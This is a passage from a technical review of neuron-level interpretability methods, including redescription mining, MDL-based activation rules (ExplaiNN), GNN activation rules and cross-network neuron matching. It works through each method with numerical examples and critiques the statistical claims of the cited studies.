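Mihelčić and colleagues know of only one group that used redescription mining on a convolutional network before them. In *Explaining a Deep Spatiotemporal Land Cover Classifier with Attention and Redescription Mining*, Méger, Courteille and colleagues (2022) studied a network that sorts pixels in satellite images of the island of Réunion into 11 classes, such as pasture, water and urban area. For each pixel, the network uses 21 images from one year. Each image has six channels, four for bands of light and two for indices of vegetation and water.

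One view contained the activations of neurons in a layer that Méger and colleagues chose. Each channel in that layer has 32 filters at three positions in time, and they counted each position as a separate neuron, giving 96 neurons per channel. The other view described how a pixel changes over the year. To build it, they divided the values in each channel into low, medium and high, and looked for sequences such as "high, later medium, later high", with any gaps in between. They kept 40 of these patterns per channel and recorded which pixels had each one. Such patterns mean something to a reader, unlike the brightness of a single pixel on a single day.

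They then used ReReMi, a general-purpose redescription mining algorithm that starts with the best-matching pairs of single columns and adds columns as long as this improves the match. Méger and colleagues allowed up to four neurons on one side and one pattern on the other, and ran the search separately for each of four predicted classes and each channel. For pasture, they found that neuron 10 of the near-infrared channel tends to be above 3.35 when the pixel has high values in at least 20 of the 21 images, which indicates vegetation all year round. The index is 0.42, and both rules are true of 40% of the pixels that the network classified as pasture. The best match, with an index of 0.66 and a support of 60%, was for water and involved a neuron in the water index channel. The lowest index was 0.08. The redescriptions together covered 91% of the network's pasture decisions, 73% of those for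 water, 72% for rocks and 65% for urban areas.

These matches are weaker than they look. If both pasture rules are true of 40% of the pixels and the index is 0.42, at least one rule is true of 0.40/0.42, or 95%, of the pixels. Two unrelated rules with the same combined size would overlap on at least 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%, of the pixels, so the 40% overlap is barely above chance. For water, the overlap is 60%, compared with at least 55% by chance. The p-values are still low because there are so many pixels, more than 60,000 for pasture alone.

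Searching within one predicted class also limits what the rules can explain. The rule for neuron 10 relates it to some pasture pixels rather than others. The neuron's activation may exceed 3.35 just as often for sugar cane, and if so, it would not help the network recognise pasture. Méger and colleagues write that it's unclear how far these patterns account for the network's decisions, and they suggest masking as a test.

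Which redescriptions are found also depends on the search settings. Méger and colleagues expected the near-infrared channel to help with an inland pond because vegetation surrounds it, but the search found no redescription for water in that channel. When they lowered the minimum support from 5% to 1% of the pixels, five appeared, including two that used patterns for inland water. A missing redescription therefore doesn't show that the network ignores something. In a later extension of the work, *Explaining the decisions and the functioning of a convolutional spatiotemporal land cover classifier*, Pelous, Méger and colleagues (2024) report that such rules can explain incorrect decisions as well as correct ones.

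### How ExItNeRdoM describes one neuron

General-purpose algorithms such as ReReMi look for the best redescriptions in the whole dataset, so a neuron without a very good match may not appear in any of them. Mihelčić and colleagues wanted a description of every neuron, so their framework ExItNeRdoM, released as a preprint in January 2025, runs a separate search for each one.

The method uses predictive clustering trees, which generalise ordinary decision trees. Each node is a cluster of similar entities. The training algorithm chooses the split that most reduces the variation of the targets within the clusters, and the tree's prediction for an entity is the centre of that entity's cluster. Since we can add up variation over many targets, a single tree can predict a hundred yes-or-no labels together, while an ordinary C4.5 tree predicts only one.

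The search begins by dividing the neuron's range into intervals with the Freedman-Diaconis rule. Each interval serves as both a rule about the neuron and a class. A decision tree then learns to predict each patient's class from another view of the data, such as clinical measures. Suppose there are 100 patients and the neuron has three intervals (in practice there would usually be more). The tree splits the patients by a memory score, then splits those with low scores by brain glucose uptake.

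| | Neuron 0–1 | Neuron 1–2 | Neuron 2–3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory score 20 or more | 56 | 11 | 3 | 70 |
| Memory score below 20, uptake 5 or more | 4 | 11 | 1 | 16 |
| Memory score below 20, uptake below 5 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

Every node of the tree gives a rule, including nodes it splits further, and the program compares each rule with each interval. The lowest interval matches "memory score 20 or more" with an index of 56/(60 + 70 − 56), or 0.76. The highest interval matches "memory score below 20 and uptake below 5" with 11/(15 + 14 − 11), or 0.61. The middle interval has no good match, since its best index is 0.37. The program keeps the pairs that pass the thresholds for the index, the p-value and the support. It can also train a few extra trees on random subsets of the columns to get more varied rules.

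Next, the program tries to widen the intervals. "Memory score below 20" is true of 30 patients and has an index of only 0.36 with the highest interval. Joining the middle and highest intervals with "or" raises the index to 26/(40 + 30 − 26), or 0.59. The joined intervals don't have to be neighbours, so a rule may describe a neuron by two separate parts of its range.

If there are more than two views, the redescription also needs a rule from each remaining view. For the highest interval, the program labels the 11 patients for whom both rules are true, and a tree over the third view learns to predict this label. One tree can predict many labels, which helps because the program has many unfinished redescriptions to complete. Suppose the tree finds a rule that is true of 12 patients. Ten of them are among the 11, another satisfies only one of the first two rules, and the last satisfies neither.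 All three rules are then true of ten patients and at least one is true of 19, so the index falls from 0.61 to 0.53.

With this design, a neuron with an excellent match in one view and none in another doesn't get a complete redescription. To find such partial matches, we would have to run the program again on pairs of views.

Finally, the program looks for groups of neurons. It uses the clinical rules as targets and grows a tree over the chosen neuron's layer, so the tree can combine that neuron with others. It keeps only the resulting rules that contain the chosen neuron, and it can then alternate between the two views as CARTwheels does. In our example, suppose a second neuron is above 0.5 for 10 of the 11 patients in the middle interval with low memory scores and higher uptake, but for only two of the other 14 patients in that interval. The rule "the first neuron is between 1 and 2 and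 the second is above 0.5" is then true of 12 patients, and its index is 10/(12 + 16 − 10), or 0.56, compared with 0.37 for the first neuron alone.

For each neuron, the program returns one set of redescriptions in which that neuron is the only one from its layer, and another in which it appears with other neurons from that layer. Mihelčić and colleagues use both sets because objects in an image, such as a window or a cup, often correspond to groups of neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss. An ordinary search for groups, however, would leave out many neurons.

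The two sets also support different conclusions. If a neuron matches a clinical rule by itself, its activation is enough to pick out roughly the patients the rule describes. In a group, the match may depend mostly on the other neurons. Mihelčić and colleagues note that many redescriptions contain neurons with very wide intervals, from which we can learn little about what those neurons do. A simple way to check a neuron's contribution would be to delete its condition and see how much the index falls.

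### An example from dementia

Mihelčić and colleagues trained a network to sort patients into five groups: cognitively normal, small memory concern, early mild cognitive impairment, late mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. They then related the 24 neurons in its last hidden layer to clinical data. In one simple redescription, neuron 9's activation is between 0 and 0.485 for roughly the same patients who score between 1 and 10 on the Clinical Dementia Rating, where higher scores mean more severe symptoms. Both conditions hold for 125 patients, with an index of 0.828, so only about 26 patients meet just one of them. If these patients are from the 275 in the test data, we would expect about 69 to meet both conditions by chance. Neuron 9 therefore has low activation when patients show signs of impairment.

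A more complicated redescription links three neurons to five clinical measures:

| Column | Interval |
|---|---|
| Neuron 23 | 0.98 to 1.41 |
| Neuron 8 | 1.14 to 2.32 |
| Neuron 21 | 0.74 to 1.61 |
| Rating of everyday organisation | 1.0 to 2.5 |
| Immediate recall of a word list | 23 to 55 |
| General test of cognition (ADAS13) | 15 to 23 |
| Glucose uptake in the brain | 4.84 to 6.43 |
| Questionnaire on everyday activities | 2 to 9 |

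In 12 patients, all three neurons and all five measures are within their intervals. In 16 patients, this is true of all the neurons, all the measures or both, so the index is 12/16, or 0.75. Of these 16 patients, eight have early impairment, seven have late impairment and one has Alzheimer's disease.

Mihelčić and colleagues call this an equivalence and write that the neurons have these activations "if and only if" the measures are in their intervals. This is not literally true, because there are four exceptions. If all four satisfy the same side of the redescription, one direction of the "if and only if" always holds and the other holds for 12 of 16 patients. If two satisfy each side, both directions hold for 12 of 14, or 86%. In general, when one side of a redescription is true, the other is also true in at least a share J of the cases, which is at least 75% for an index of 0.75. This applies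 only to the patients in the data.

Under this reading, a low index means little. With an index of 0.3, each direction of the "if and only if" could hold only 46% of the time, so both would fail more often than they hold.

The reported p-value is 7.85 × 10⁻¹³. Mihelčić and colleagues don't state how many patients they used to calculate it, and with 275 the formula gives about 10⁻¹¹. Either value would rule out chance if someone had chosen the pair of rules in advance, but the program chose this pair because it matched. There are 2,024 ways to choose three of 24 neurons and 237,336 ways to choose five of the network's 33 input columns, which makes about 480 million combinations before choosing the intervals. The program tries only a small fraction of these, but it searches for the best matches, so we can't take the p-value at face value.

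It's more convincing if a redescription also holds for other patients. Mihelčić and colleagues searched for redescriptions in the data they had used to test the network, and then checked them on the data they had used to train it. They print four for the dementia network:

| Neurons | Dementia rating | Index where found | Index on training data | Diagnoses in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
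| 9 from 1.32 to 3.3 | 0 (and a memory rating from 1 to 1.6) | 0.78 | 0.63 | 94 normal, 28 memory concern |
| 21 from 1.4 to 3.1, 2 from 5.25 to 13.97 | 4 to 10 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 63 Alzheimer's, 4 late impairment |
| 21 up to 1.6, 20 at 0, 4 from 1.26 to 3.76, 2 up to 2.7 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 111 normal, 62 memory concern, 35 early and 7 late impairment |
| 4 up to 0.55, 0 from 1.5 to 13.4 | 2.5 to 10 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 98 Alzheimer's, 16 late and 3 early impairment |

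The index fell for three of the four but remained well above what we would expect by chance. This is good evidence that these neurons are associated with the severity of dementia. The values are still somewhat inflated, because Mihelčić and colleagues selected only redescriptions with an index above 0.6 on the training data. Of the 295 they had found, 38 passed this and their other filters, which removed rules with broad support or a wide mix of diagnoses.

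Neuron 21 appears in two of the four. Its activation is high in a group made up almost entirely of Alzheimer's patients and low in a mostly healthy group.

But we should be careful about inferring a neuron's function from what it is associated with. Mihelčić and colleagues conclude that the three neurons in the larger example are "predominantly involved in the detection" of early and late impairment, because 15 of the 16 patients have one of these diagnoses. They don't report how many patients with the same diagnoses are outside the group, and there are probably many. These neurons are also in the last hidden layer of a network that predicts diagnoses. Many neurons there should be associated with anything that is associated with the diagnosis, whether or not the network uses them to predict it.

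### How many neurons get a description?

Mihelčić and colleagues compared ExItNeRdoM with ReReMi and with GCLUS-RM, a general-purpose program that also uses predictive clustering trees. They related four networks to each network's original data. One recognises handwritten digits, and its data view consists of pixels. Another is BERT, a language model that they used to sort news articles into four categories, and its data view lists how prominent each of 960 words is in an article. The other two diagnose dementia and breast cancer. The table gives the number of neurons that each program described alone and in groups.

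| Network | Neurons | ExItNeRdoM (alone / in groups) | GCLUS-RM (alone / in groups) | ReReMi (alone / in groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 | 99 / 100 | 11 / 92 | 0 / 0 |
| News (BERT) | 768 | 612 / 749 | 5 / 76 | 0 / 0 |
| Dementia | 24 | 18 / 18 | 4 / 17 | 9 / 13 |
| Breast cancer | 64 | 51 / 52 | 4 / 13 | 9 / 10 |

ExItNeRdoM described far more neurons individually than the other programs in every case, partly because it is designed to run a search for each neuron, while the others run one for the whole dataset. It can also return up to 1,000 redescriptions in each of a neuron's two sets, while GCLUS-RM returned 1,000 in total for the digits. We don't know how many neurons GCLUS-RM would describe individually if someone ran it once per neuron. For groups of neurons, GCLUS-RM's results on the digits and the dementia network are already close to ExItNeRdoM's.

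The other programs are sometimes more accurate. On the dementia data, ReReMi's redescriptions have an average index of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for ExItNeRdoM, and on breast cancer the averages are 0.99 and 0.77. We would expect this if ReReMi describes only the neurons that are easy to describe. On breast cancer, though, Mihelčić and colleagues found that ReReMi and GCLUS-RM both produced many nearly identical redescriptions.

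On the medical data, searching for groups added only one neuron for breast cancer and none for dementia. For BERT, it added at least 137. This fits the idea that neurons in larger networks are harder to understand one at a time, but four networks are too few to be sure. The medical searches were also simpler, because Mihelčić and colleagues allowed only "and" in the rules.

A neuron counts as described if it has at least one redescription with an index of 0.3 or more, which is a weak requirement. The average index is much higher, at 0.78 for the digits and 0.76 for BERT, but Mihelčić and colleagues don't report the average support, and we have seen that broad rules can reach 0.67 by chance. Describing 99 out of 100 neurons for the digits is also less surprising than it seems, because the network computes these neurons from the pixels, so some rule over pixels must describe each of them.

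In principle, the words in the news articles are easier to interpret. One redescription links six BERT neurons to the words "aspx", "Wednesday" and "target". It has an index of 0.88 on the test articles and 0.64 on the training articles, and all 856 training articles in its support are about business. Mihelčić and colleagues consider the three words a reasonable fit for business news and suggest that "target" refers to deadlines or goals.

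But the condition on "Wednesday" is a weight between 0 and 0.08, which articles without the word also meet. "Aspx" is a web page format, and "target" is a common term in the code for web links. The neurons may therefore be associated with leftover web code in business articles rather than with business vocabulary. Reading a few of the 57 test articles in the support would settle this.

### Running time

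The search time for a single neuron grows roughly in proportion to the number of columns in the largest view, and slightly faster than the number of entities. Since the program repeats the search for every neuron, doubling the number of neurons in each layer can quadruple the total time. In tests on pairs of small digit networks, the time grew linearly with the number of images from 1,000 to 3,500, and somewhat faster after that.

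Extra views are a bigger problem because the program can complete each two-view redescription in many ways. With 512 neurons per view, there are 22 million ways to choose three neurons from one view and about 5 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose three from each of two further views. ExItNeRdoM therefore keeps only a limited number of candidates in memory. In the largest experiment, Mihelčić and colleagues reduced this limit from 30,000 to 1,500, so the program may have discarded some good redescriptions before completing them.

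In that experiment, ExItNeRdoM took 14 days to relate four image networks to each other, with 2,048 neurons in total and 5,000 images. It finished most neurons within a few days. GCLUS-RM took 16 days on the same data, but it used one thread, while ExItNeRdoM used 30 and so ran up to 30 searches at once. On a single thread, ExItNeRdoM may have needed up to 420 days, though it also described far more neurons.

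Mihelčić and colleagues estimate that shallower trees and fewer random restarts would make their method at least five times faster. The searches for different neurons are independent, so we can also run it on only the neurons we care about, even in a very large network.

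## How can a small set of rules describe the links between two layers?

ExItNeRdoM can return up to 2,000 redescriptions for a single neuron, or 200,000 for a layer of 100 neurons. An overview of how two layers are linked needs far fewer, so ExplaiNN, the method from Fischer and colleagues, scores a whole set of rules together rather than each one separately.

### Why listing every strong rule fails

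Suppose ten neurons in one layer and ten in the next are always active on the same inputs. Any group of the first ten then perfectly predicts any group of the second ten. Each set of ten contains 1,023 non-empty groups, so this single fact about the network produces 1,023 × 1,023 = 1,046,529 perfect rules, and a stricter threshold for rule strength removes none of them.

This also happens outside neural networks. Fischer (2022), in *more than the sum of its parts*, ran several older rule-mining programs on ordinary datasets and got thousands to millions of rules even from very small tables. Some runs needed more than 256 GB of memory and didn't finish.

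### Choosing rules by the bits they save

The minimum description length principle, or MDL, gives us a way to choose between sets of rules. Imagine sending the table of activations to someone else. If the table has regularities, we can save bits by first sending rules that describe them and then sending only the details that the rules leave open. The best set of rules M for the data D is the one with the smallest total

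L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits for the rules and L(D | M) is the number of bits for the table once the receiver has the rules. *Seqret* (2025) uses the same formula to find rules in sequences of events. We only have to calculate these lengths, so nobody needs to send anything.

If a neuron is active on m of n inputs, there are C(n, m) possible sets of m inputs, so identifying the right one takes log₂ C(n, m) bits. A rule X → Y reduces the number of bits needed because the receiver already knows on which inputs X is true. If X is true on r inputs and the neurons in Y are all active on s of these, identifying the s inputs takes only log₂ C(r, s) bits. We then send the remaining activations of the neurons in Y in the usual way.

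Suppose there are 100 inputs and neuron h in the upper layer is active on 20 of them. Neurons a, b and c in the lower layer are also active on 20 inputs each. All three are active together on 18 of h's 20 inputs, and each is active on two inputs where h is not. Naming one neuron out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

| Bits needed for | No rules | h → a, h → b, h → c | h → a, b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
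| Naming the neurons in the rules | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Inputs on which the rules hold | 0 | 22.7 | 7.6 |
| Remaining activations of a, b and c | 206.6 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Total | 206.6 | 119.5 | 84.4 |

One rule for all three neurons takes fewer bits than three separate rules because we name h once and send the 18 inputs once. Adding the rule "h → a and b" would take another 30 bits and save none, since the larger rule already covers those activations. For the same reason, the million rules in the earlier example reduce to one.

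We also leave out weak associations. Suppose neuron d is active on 20 inputs and shares ten of them with h, where we would expect four by chance. The rule "h → d" shortens the encoding of d's column from 68.9 to 61.5 bits, but naming the two neurons takes 20 bits, so we leave the rule out. With 1,000 inputs and the same proportions, the rule would save 57 bits and we would keep it. The required strength of an association therefore depends on the amount of data, and nobody has to set a threshold by hand.

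The full formula of Fischer and colleagues also includes the bits needed to encode the number of neurons in each rule and the counts, and it gives shorter codes to neurons that are often active.

### How ExplaiNN searches

Even for small layers, we can't compare all the possible sets of rules. Two layers of ten neurons allow about a million rules, and any selection from that million is a possible answer. ExplaiNN therefore builds up one set step by step and may miss the best one. It counts a neuron as active if its activation is positive, and then works as follows:

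1. Start without rules, so that each neuron's column has its full cost.
2. For each neuron y in the second layer, list the neurons in the first layer that y usually accompanies. A neuron x gets onto the list if y is active on more than a share θ of the inputs on which x is active. Put the highest shares first.
3. Try the first neuron on the list as the left side of a rule for y, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. For a group of m neurons, try the condition "at least k of these are active" for every k from 1 to m. Add the rule that saves the most bits, if any of them saves bits.
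4. Look for two rules whose left sides differ by at most µ neurons. Try to replace them with a single rule that has both right sides, and whose left side is either everything in the two left sides or only what they share.
5. Repeat step 4 until no merger saves bits.

"At least k of these" is the M-of-N form that Towell and Shavlik used. It is equivalent to "or" when k is 1 and to "and" when k is the number of conditions. ExplaiNN needs "or" because the left side of a rule can consist of class labels, and the network assigns only one class to an image. A neuron that is active for both pugs and Pekinese can therefore be described by "pug or Pekinese", since "pug and Pekinese" would never be true.

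Values of k between the extremes help with noise. If five neurons belong together but each is inactive on a random 10% of the inputs where it should be active, all five are active on only 59% of these inputs, while at least four are active on 92%. ExplaiNN also allows some neurons on the right side of a rule to be inactive, and uses extra bits to correct the table wherever this happens.

The sorted list saves a lot of time. With 20 neurons on it, there are 210 conditions to try, compared with over a million possible groups. But a neuron that matters only in combination may be left off the list. Suppose y is active exactly when x₁ and x₂ both are, and each of these is active on a random half of the inputs. Then y is active only half of the time that x₁ is, and the same is true for x₂. If θ is 0.5 or higher, the list leaves out both neurons and the search misses a perfect rule.

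Fischer and colleagues describe θ and µ as ways to save time. Setting θ to zero and µ as high as possible gives the best compression, but the search then takes longer and may return more rules that don't interest the user.

Step 3 adds at most one rule for each neuron in the second layer, and each merger removes one, so the number of rules can't exceed the number of neurons in that layer. ExplaiNN returned between a few hundred and 3,000 rules in experiments on real images. It took minutes for the smaller tasks and up to six hours for the largest.

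### Chains from the labels towards the image

To describe more than two layers, Fischer and colleagues start with rules from the class labels to the last hidden layer. They then use the groups of neurons on the right sides of these rules as the left sides of new rules, which lead to the previous layer. They repeat this step until they reach a convolutional layer. For example, a chain might run from "totem pole" to a group of neurons in the last hidden layer, and then to a group in the layer before it.

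The network computes from neurons to classes, the opposite direction to these rules, and this affects what the rules can explain. "Totem pole → neuron 5" means that neuron 5 is usually active for totem poles, not that it is active because of them or mainly for them. Suppose neuron 5 is active on 5,000 of 10,000 images, including all 1,000 images of one class. The rule from that class to neuron 5 saves about 290 bits, so ExplaiNN could well keep it. But the class accounts for only a fifth of the images on which neuron 5 is active, so as a description of the neuron, the rule has perfect precision but low recall.

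A chain can also fail even if each of its links is strong. Suppose a class has ten images, and neuron y is active on eight of them and on 92 images outside the class. If neuron z is active on 80 of those 92 but on none of the eight, the rule "y → z" holds 80% of the time, even though y and z are never active together on an image of the class. We can check for this by measuring how often the last neurons in a chain are active on the images the chain started from. ExplaiNN can look for rules between any two sets of neurons, so it could also link the labels to an early layer directly.

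### Tests with planted rules

Nobody knows the correct rules for a real network, so Fischer and colleagues first tested ExplaiNN on artificial tables with 10,000 rows. They planted between 10 and 500 rules with up to five columns on each side. Each rule applied to 2–8% of the rows and held in 50–100% of those rows. The team then flipped 0.1% of the entries at random and added five columns of noise. ExplaiNN found most of the planted rules exactly and returned no redundant ones.

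In a second test, with 100 rules, they flipped up to 10% of the entries. Most entries were originally zero, so the table then contained more noise than signal. They report that ExplaiNN remained robust when there was almost as much noise as signal.

These tests show that the search works when the data contain rules of the kind it looks for. Real activations are harder because they may not follow such rules. Neurons in the same layer also share inputs and tend to deviate together, so their irregularities aren't random flips.

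### Digits, dogs and totem poles

Fischer and colleagues next trained a small convolutional network to recognize handwritten digits, with 99% accuracy. They treated each position in a filter's map as a separate neuron, and the rules link digits to groups of positions. For one filter in the first layer, an image generated to excite it looks like a maze, and its average activation for each digit just looks like the digit. The rules pick out parts that digits share, such as a curve at the top left of both 2 and 3. Another filter responds to the area around the digit.

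Most of the other examples come from VGG-S, a larger network trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. The five neurons for flat-faced dogs belong to a rule whose left side joins seven breeds with "or". To see what the neurons in such a group have in common, Fischer and colleagues generate an image that excites all of them together.

Some rules separate similar classes. ExplaiNN found one group of neurons for both huskies and malamutes, another for huskies only and a third for malamutes only. The shared group's image shows features typical of both breeds, the husky image has a sharper head, and the malamute image has fluffier fur. Great Danes have three rules, whose images resemble dogs that look quite different from each other. One surprising rule links a group of neurons to both jackfruits and squirrel monkeys. Fischer points out that the top of the monkey's head looks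 like the fruit.

The chain for totem poles passes through two hidden layers whose images resemble the carved animals on the poles. In the last convolutional layer, it reaches groups for vertical structures in the centre of the image and for roof-like shapes and eyes near the top. A chain for nine dog breeds leads to images of animals seen from the side and, further down the chain, to legs at the bottom of the image and a horizontal edge like a back. Fischer and colleagues consider this pattern a sign of overfitting, because many training photographs of these breeds show the dog from the side.

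All these interpretations depend on what a person sees in a generated image, and Fischer and colleagues concede that this leaves room for interpretation. It would help to compare these images with ones generated for random groups of the same size, especially if people judged them without knowing which groups came from rules. Fischer reports that images look sharper when a rule has more neurons on its right side, so the image for five neurons may be clearer than the images for each one partly because the group is larger.

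Finally, Fischer and colleagues compared the original VGG-S with a version fine-tuned (trained further) to recognise 102 kinds of flowers. They found rules between the flower classes and the last hidden layer, and generated images for the same neurons in both networks. The shapes and patterns were almost identical, although the colours were weaker in the original. Some images from the fine-tuned network still contained eyes and beaks.

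They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changed how the network uses its existing neurons and created few new ones. This is plausible, but they judged the similarity by eye. Comparing the same neurons' activations on the same flower images would test this conclusion more directly.

### What happens when the weights are removed

Fischer and colleagues also tested whether VGG-S depends on the neurons in the rules. For each class, they took every neuron in the last hidden layer that shares a rule with that class, set the weights from these neurons to the class to zero, and measured how often the network still recognised the class. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen weights leading to that class.

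Accuracy fell much further with the named neurons than with the random ones for every class, and in most cases it fell to zero. The network often predicted a closely related class instead, such as "spotted salamander" for a fire salamander, "dumbbell" for a barbell or "monastery" for a palace.

This is the best evidence that the rules capture something the network uses, but removing random weights is a weak baseline. Many neurons in a ReLU layer are inactive for a given image, and removing an inactive neuron's weight changes nothing. If 10 of 1,000 neurons are active, ten random removals will hit only 0.1 of them on average, while ExplaiNN chooses neurons because they are usually active for the class. A stronger test would compare ExplaiNN's choices with the neurons that are most often active for the class, or with those that add most to the class's score.

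Accuracy on a class can also fall to zero without a large drop in that class's score. The same neurons keep their weights to all other classes, so lowering the score for "barbell" doesn't change the score for "dumbbell". The network stops recognising barbells as soon as any other class scores higher.

The test covers only the weights between the last hidden layer and the output, not the links between the two fully connected hidden layers or between these layers and the convolutional layer. Every step after the first in the totem pole chain is therefore evidence only of co-activation. The test also removes all of a class's named neurons together, so it can't show whether ExplaiNN grouped them correctly. Any other division of the same neurons into rules would give the same result.

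### Activation rules in graph neural networks

*On GNN explanability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to networks that classify graphs. A molecule, for instance, can be represented as a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds. Each layer of a graph neural network computes every node's activations from those of the node and its neighbours in the previous layer. An atom's activations in the third layer therefore depend on everything up to three bonds away.

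The INSIDE-GNN method makes a table for each layer, with one row per node and one column per neuron. A rule such as "neurons 1 and 6 → class 1" applies to a graph if both neurons are active together at at least one of its nodes. These rules run from hidden neurons to the class, the opposite direction from ExplaiNN's, and combine neurons only with "and".

INSIDE-GNN scores a rule by how surprising it is relative to its length. It first roughly estimates how likely each neuron is to be active at each node, based on how often the neuron is active overall and how many neurons are active at that node. In a small example from Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues, neurons 1 and 6 are active together in two graphs of class 1, which carries 3.13 bits of information under the initial estimates. INSIDE-GNN divides this by 1 + 0.6 × the number of neurons, here 2.2, to get a score of 1.42. It then subtracts the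 rule's score in the other class, which is zero here.

After choosing the best rule, INSIDE-GNN sets the probabilities of the activations that rule covers to 1. Those activations are no longer surprising, so describing them again adds nothing to another rule's score. This prevents redundancy much as MDL does, but INSIDE-GNN never merges or revises earlier rules.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 20 neurons on six datasets, one artificial and five from chemistry and biology. They found 20 to 60 rules for each dataset. But they allowed at most ten rules per layer and class, or 60 in total, and three datasets reached this limit, so we don't know how many rules those networks would need.

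To check whether the rules capture enough, they trained a decision tree to predict the network's answer for each graph from only the number of nodes that satisfy each rule. The tree agreed with the network on 86% to 98% of new graphs. These figures depend on how common each answer is. In the data on activity against HIV, 80% of the molecules belong to one class and the network is 99% accurate, so always predicting that class would agree with the network about 80% of the time, compared with 96% for the tree.

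They also used the rules to explain single decisions, by hiding the nodes that satisfy a rule and checking whether the network's answer changed. They call this measure "fidelity", a word that elsewhere in this report means agreement between the rules and the network. For molecules that may cause mutations, hiding these nodes changed 83% of the answers, while the best of the other methods reached 40%. But INSIDE-GNN hid about 27% of each molecule, and that method hid only about 2%. When both hid five edges, the figures were 63% and 31%.

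Even this comparison gives INSIDE-GNN an advantage, because Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tried the available rules for each graph and kept the one with the largest effect. On the reverse test, which keeps only the selected part of the graph, a method called GNNExplainer did better on most datasets.

To make the rules readable, they also looked for a second description of the nodes that satisfy each one. Each graph in the artificial dataset contains either a ring of five nodes or a "house", a square with a triangle on top. One rule applied to 474 house graphs and only 16 ring graphs. The nodes that satisfied it were almost exactly those that have two neighbours and are not in a triangle, but have one neighbour that is. These are the bottom corners of the house. For mutagenic molecules, some rules matched fragments that chemists already associate with toxicity, such as a nitrogen atom with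 two oxygen atoms.

INSIDE-GNN searches each layer separately, so it doesn't find links between consecutive hidden layers. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that searching separately can also produce the same rule in several layers. The search took between three minutes and two and a half days.

### Groups of neurons as simplicial complexes

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) uses arrows, triangles and their larger counterparts, rather than rules, to represent links between groups of neurons. An arrow from neuron a to neuron c means that suppressing a changes c. A triangle (a, b, c) means that suppressing a and b together changes c, and larger groups work the same way. A group is included only if all the smaller groups within it are also present, which makes the collection a directed simplicial complex.

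ExplaiNN counts how often neurons are active together. Bleher instead changes the input step by step until a and b are inactive, runs each changed input through the network, and tests whether c has changed by more than a set margin. Changing the input keeps the network in a state that some input could produce, which might not be true if we set a and b to zero directly.

But it also means that an arrow from a to c doesn't show that a influences c, since both may depend on the part of the input that changed. Some arrows run from a later layer to an earlier one, where no influence is possible. In the networks that Bleher built by hand, at most half of the arrows in any complex join a neuron to one it feeds directly.

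Bleher tested the method on networks with seven or eight hidden neurons that decide which quarter of a plane a point is in. In one of the handmade networks, the strongest arrows connect the neuron for each quarter with the two neurons that detect the signs of its coordinates, as they should. Trained networks gave much larger complexes, with up to 365 groups, compared with at most 23 for the handmade networks. Networks with random weights gave complexes of similar size to the trained ones, so size does not show that a network has learned anything. For one of the two designs, five of the 12 complexes from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quarter.

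Triangles and larger groups are attractive mainly because they might show effects that no single neuron has, but the method doesn't yet establish that they do. It tests whether suppressing a and b together changes c, but not whether that change differs from the effect of suppressing a or b alone. It can also miss real joint effects. In one handmade network, a neuron is active only when two others are both active, but the method never tests the three together because no arrow connects those two.

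## Does a neuron in one network have a counterpart in another?

Suppose we train two networks on the same photographs and change only the random weights they start from. We can then run both on the same images and describe the neurons of one in terms of the neurons of the other. A neuron with no counterpart in other such networks may be an accident of one training run. If it has a counterpart in every one, it probably reflects something in the data or the task, and an explanation of it may carry over to other networks.

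The numbering of neurons doesn't help us find counterparts, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network computing the same function. Neuron 12 in one network may correspond to neuron 200 in the other, to several neurons together, or to none.

### One partner or several?

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (*Convergent Learning*, 2015) trained four copies of an image network on ImageNet from different random starts. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. In the convolutional layers, Li and colleagues treated each filter as one neuron and compared it only with filters in the same layer of another copy. For each pair, they correlated the two filters' activations over all test images and positions. Correlation doesn't require a threshold for "active", and it stays the same if one network's activations are ten times larger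 than the other's.

They then paired the filters in two ways. The first gave each filter its best match, even if another filter already had the same partner. The second gave every filter a partner of its own. Both methods gave the same partner for many filters, but where they differed, the exclusive partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of filters for the same thing. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, exclusive pairing leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

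Even without exclusive pairing, many filters had no good match:

| Convolutional layer | Filters with no partner correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is also a low threshold, because it means that a linear fit to one filter predicts only 25% (0.5 squared) of the other's variation. Some pairs matched much more closely, with correlations close to 1.

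A filter with no single counterpart in the other network might still correspond to a small group of filters there. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each filter from a weighted sum of all the filters in the other network's layer. They used sparse regression (LASSO), which penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to zero, leaving only the most useful filters. On average, they could predict a filter from 4.7 filters in the other network for the first layer and 2.5 for the second.

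Predictions from so few filters were not very accurate. With the strongest penalty, the prediction error was about 0.5 in every layer, which is presumably what we would get by ignoring the other network. Using an average of 4.7 filters cut the error in the first layer to 0.235, or about half. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 filters cut it to 0.392, so about three quarters of the error remained. In the later layers, predictions were poor even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the networks really differed there or the fitting had gone wrong. A fitting problem is plausible, because adding a mild penalty lowered the error in every layer. With plenty of data, a well-fitted model without a penalty should do at least as well as one with a penalty.

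### Recurring neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked the same question about GPT-2, a model that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. For each of two model sizes, they used five copies with different random starts. In language models, each token serves as an entity, because a neuron has a separate activation for every token. They correlated the activations of every neuron in one copy with those of every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens.

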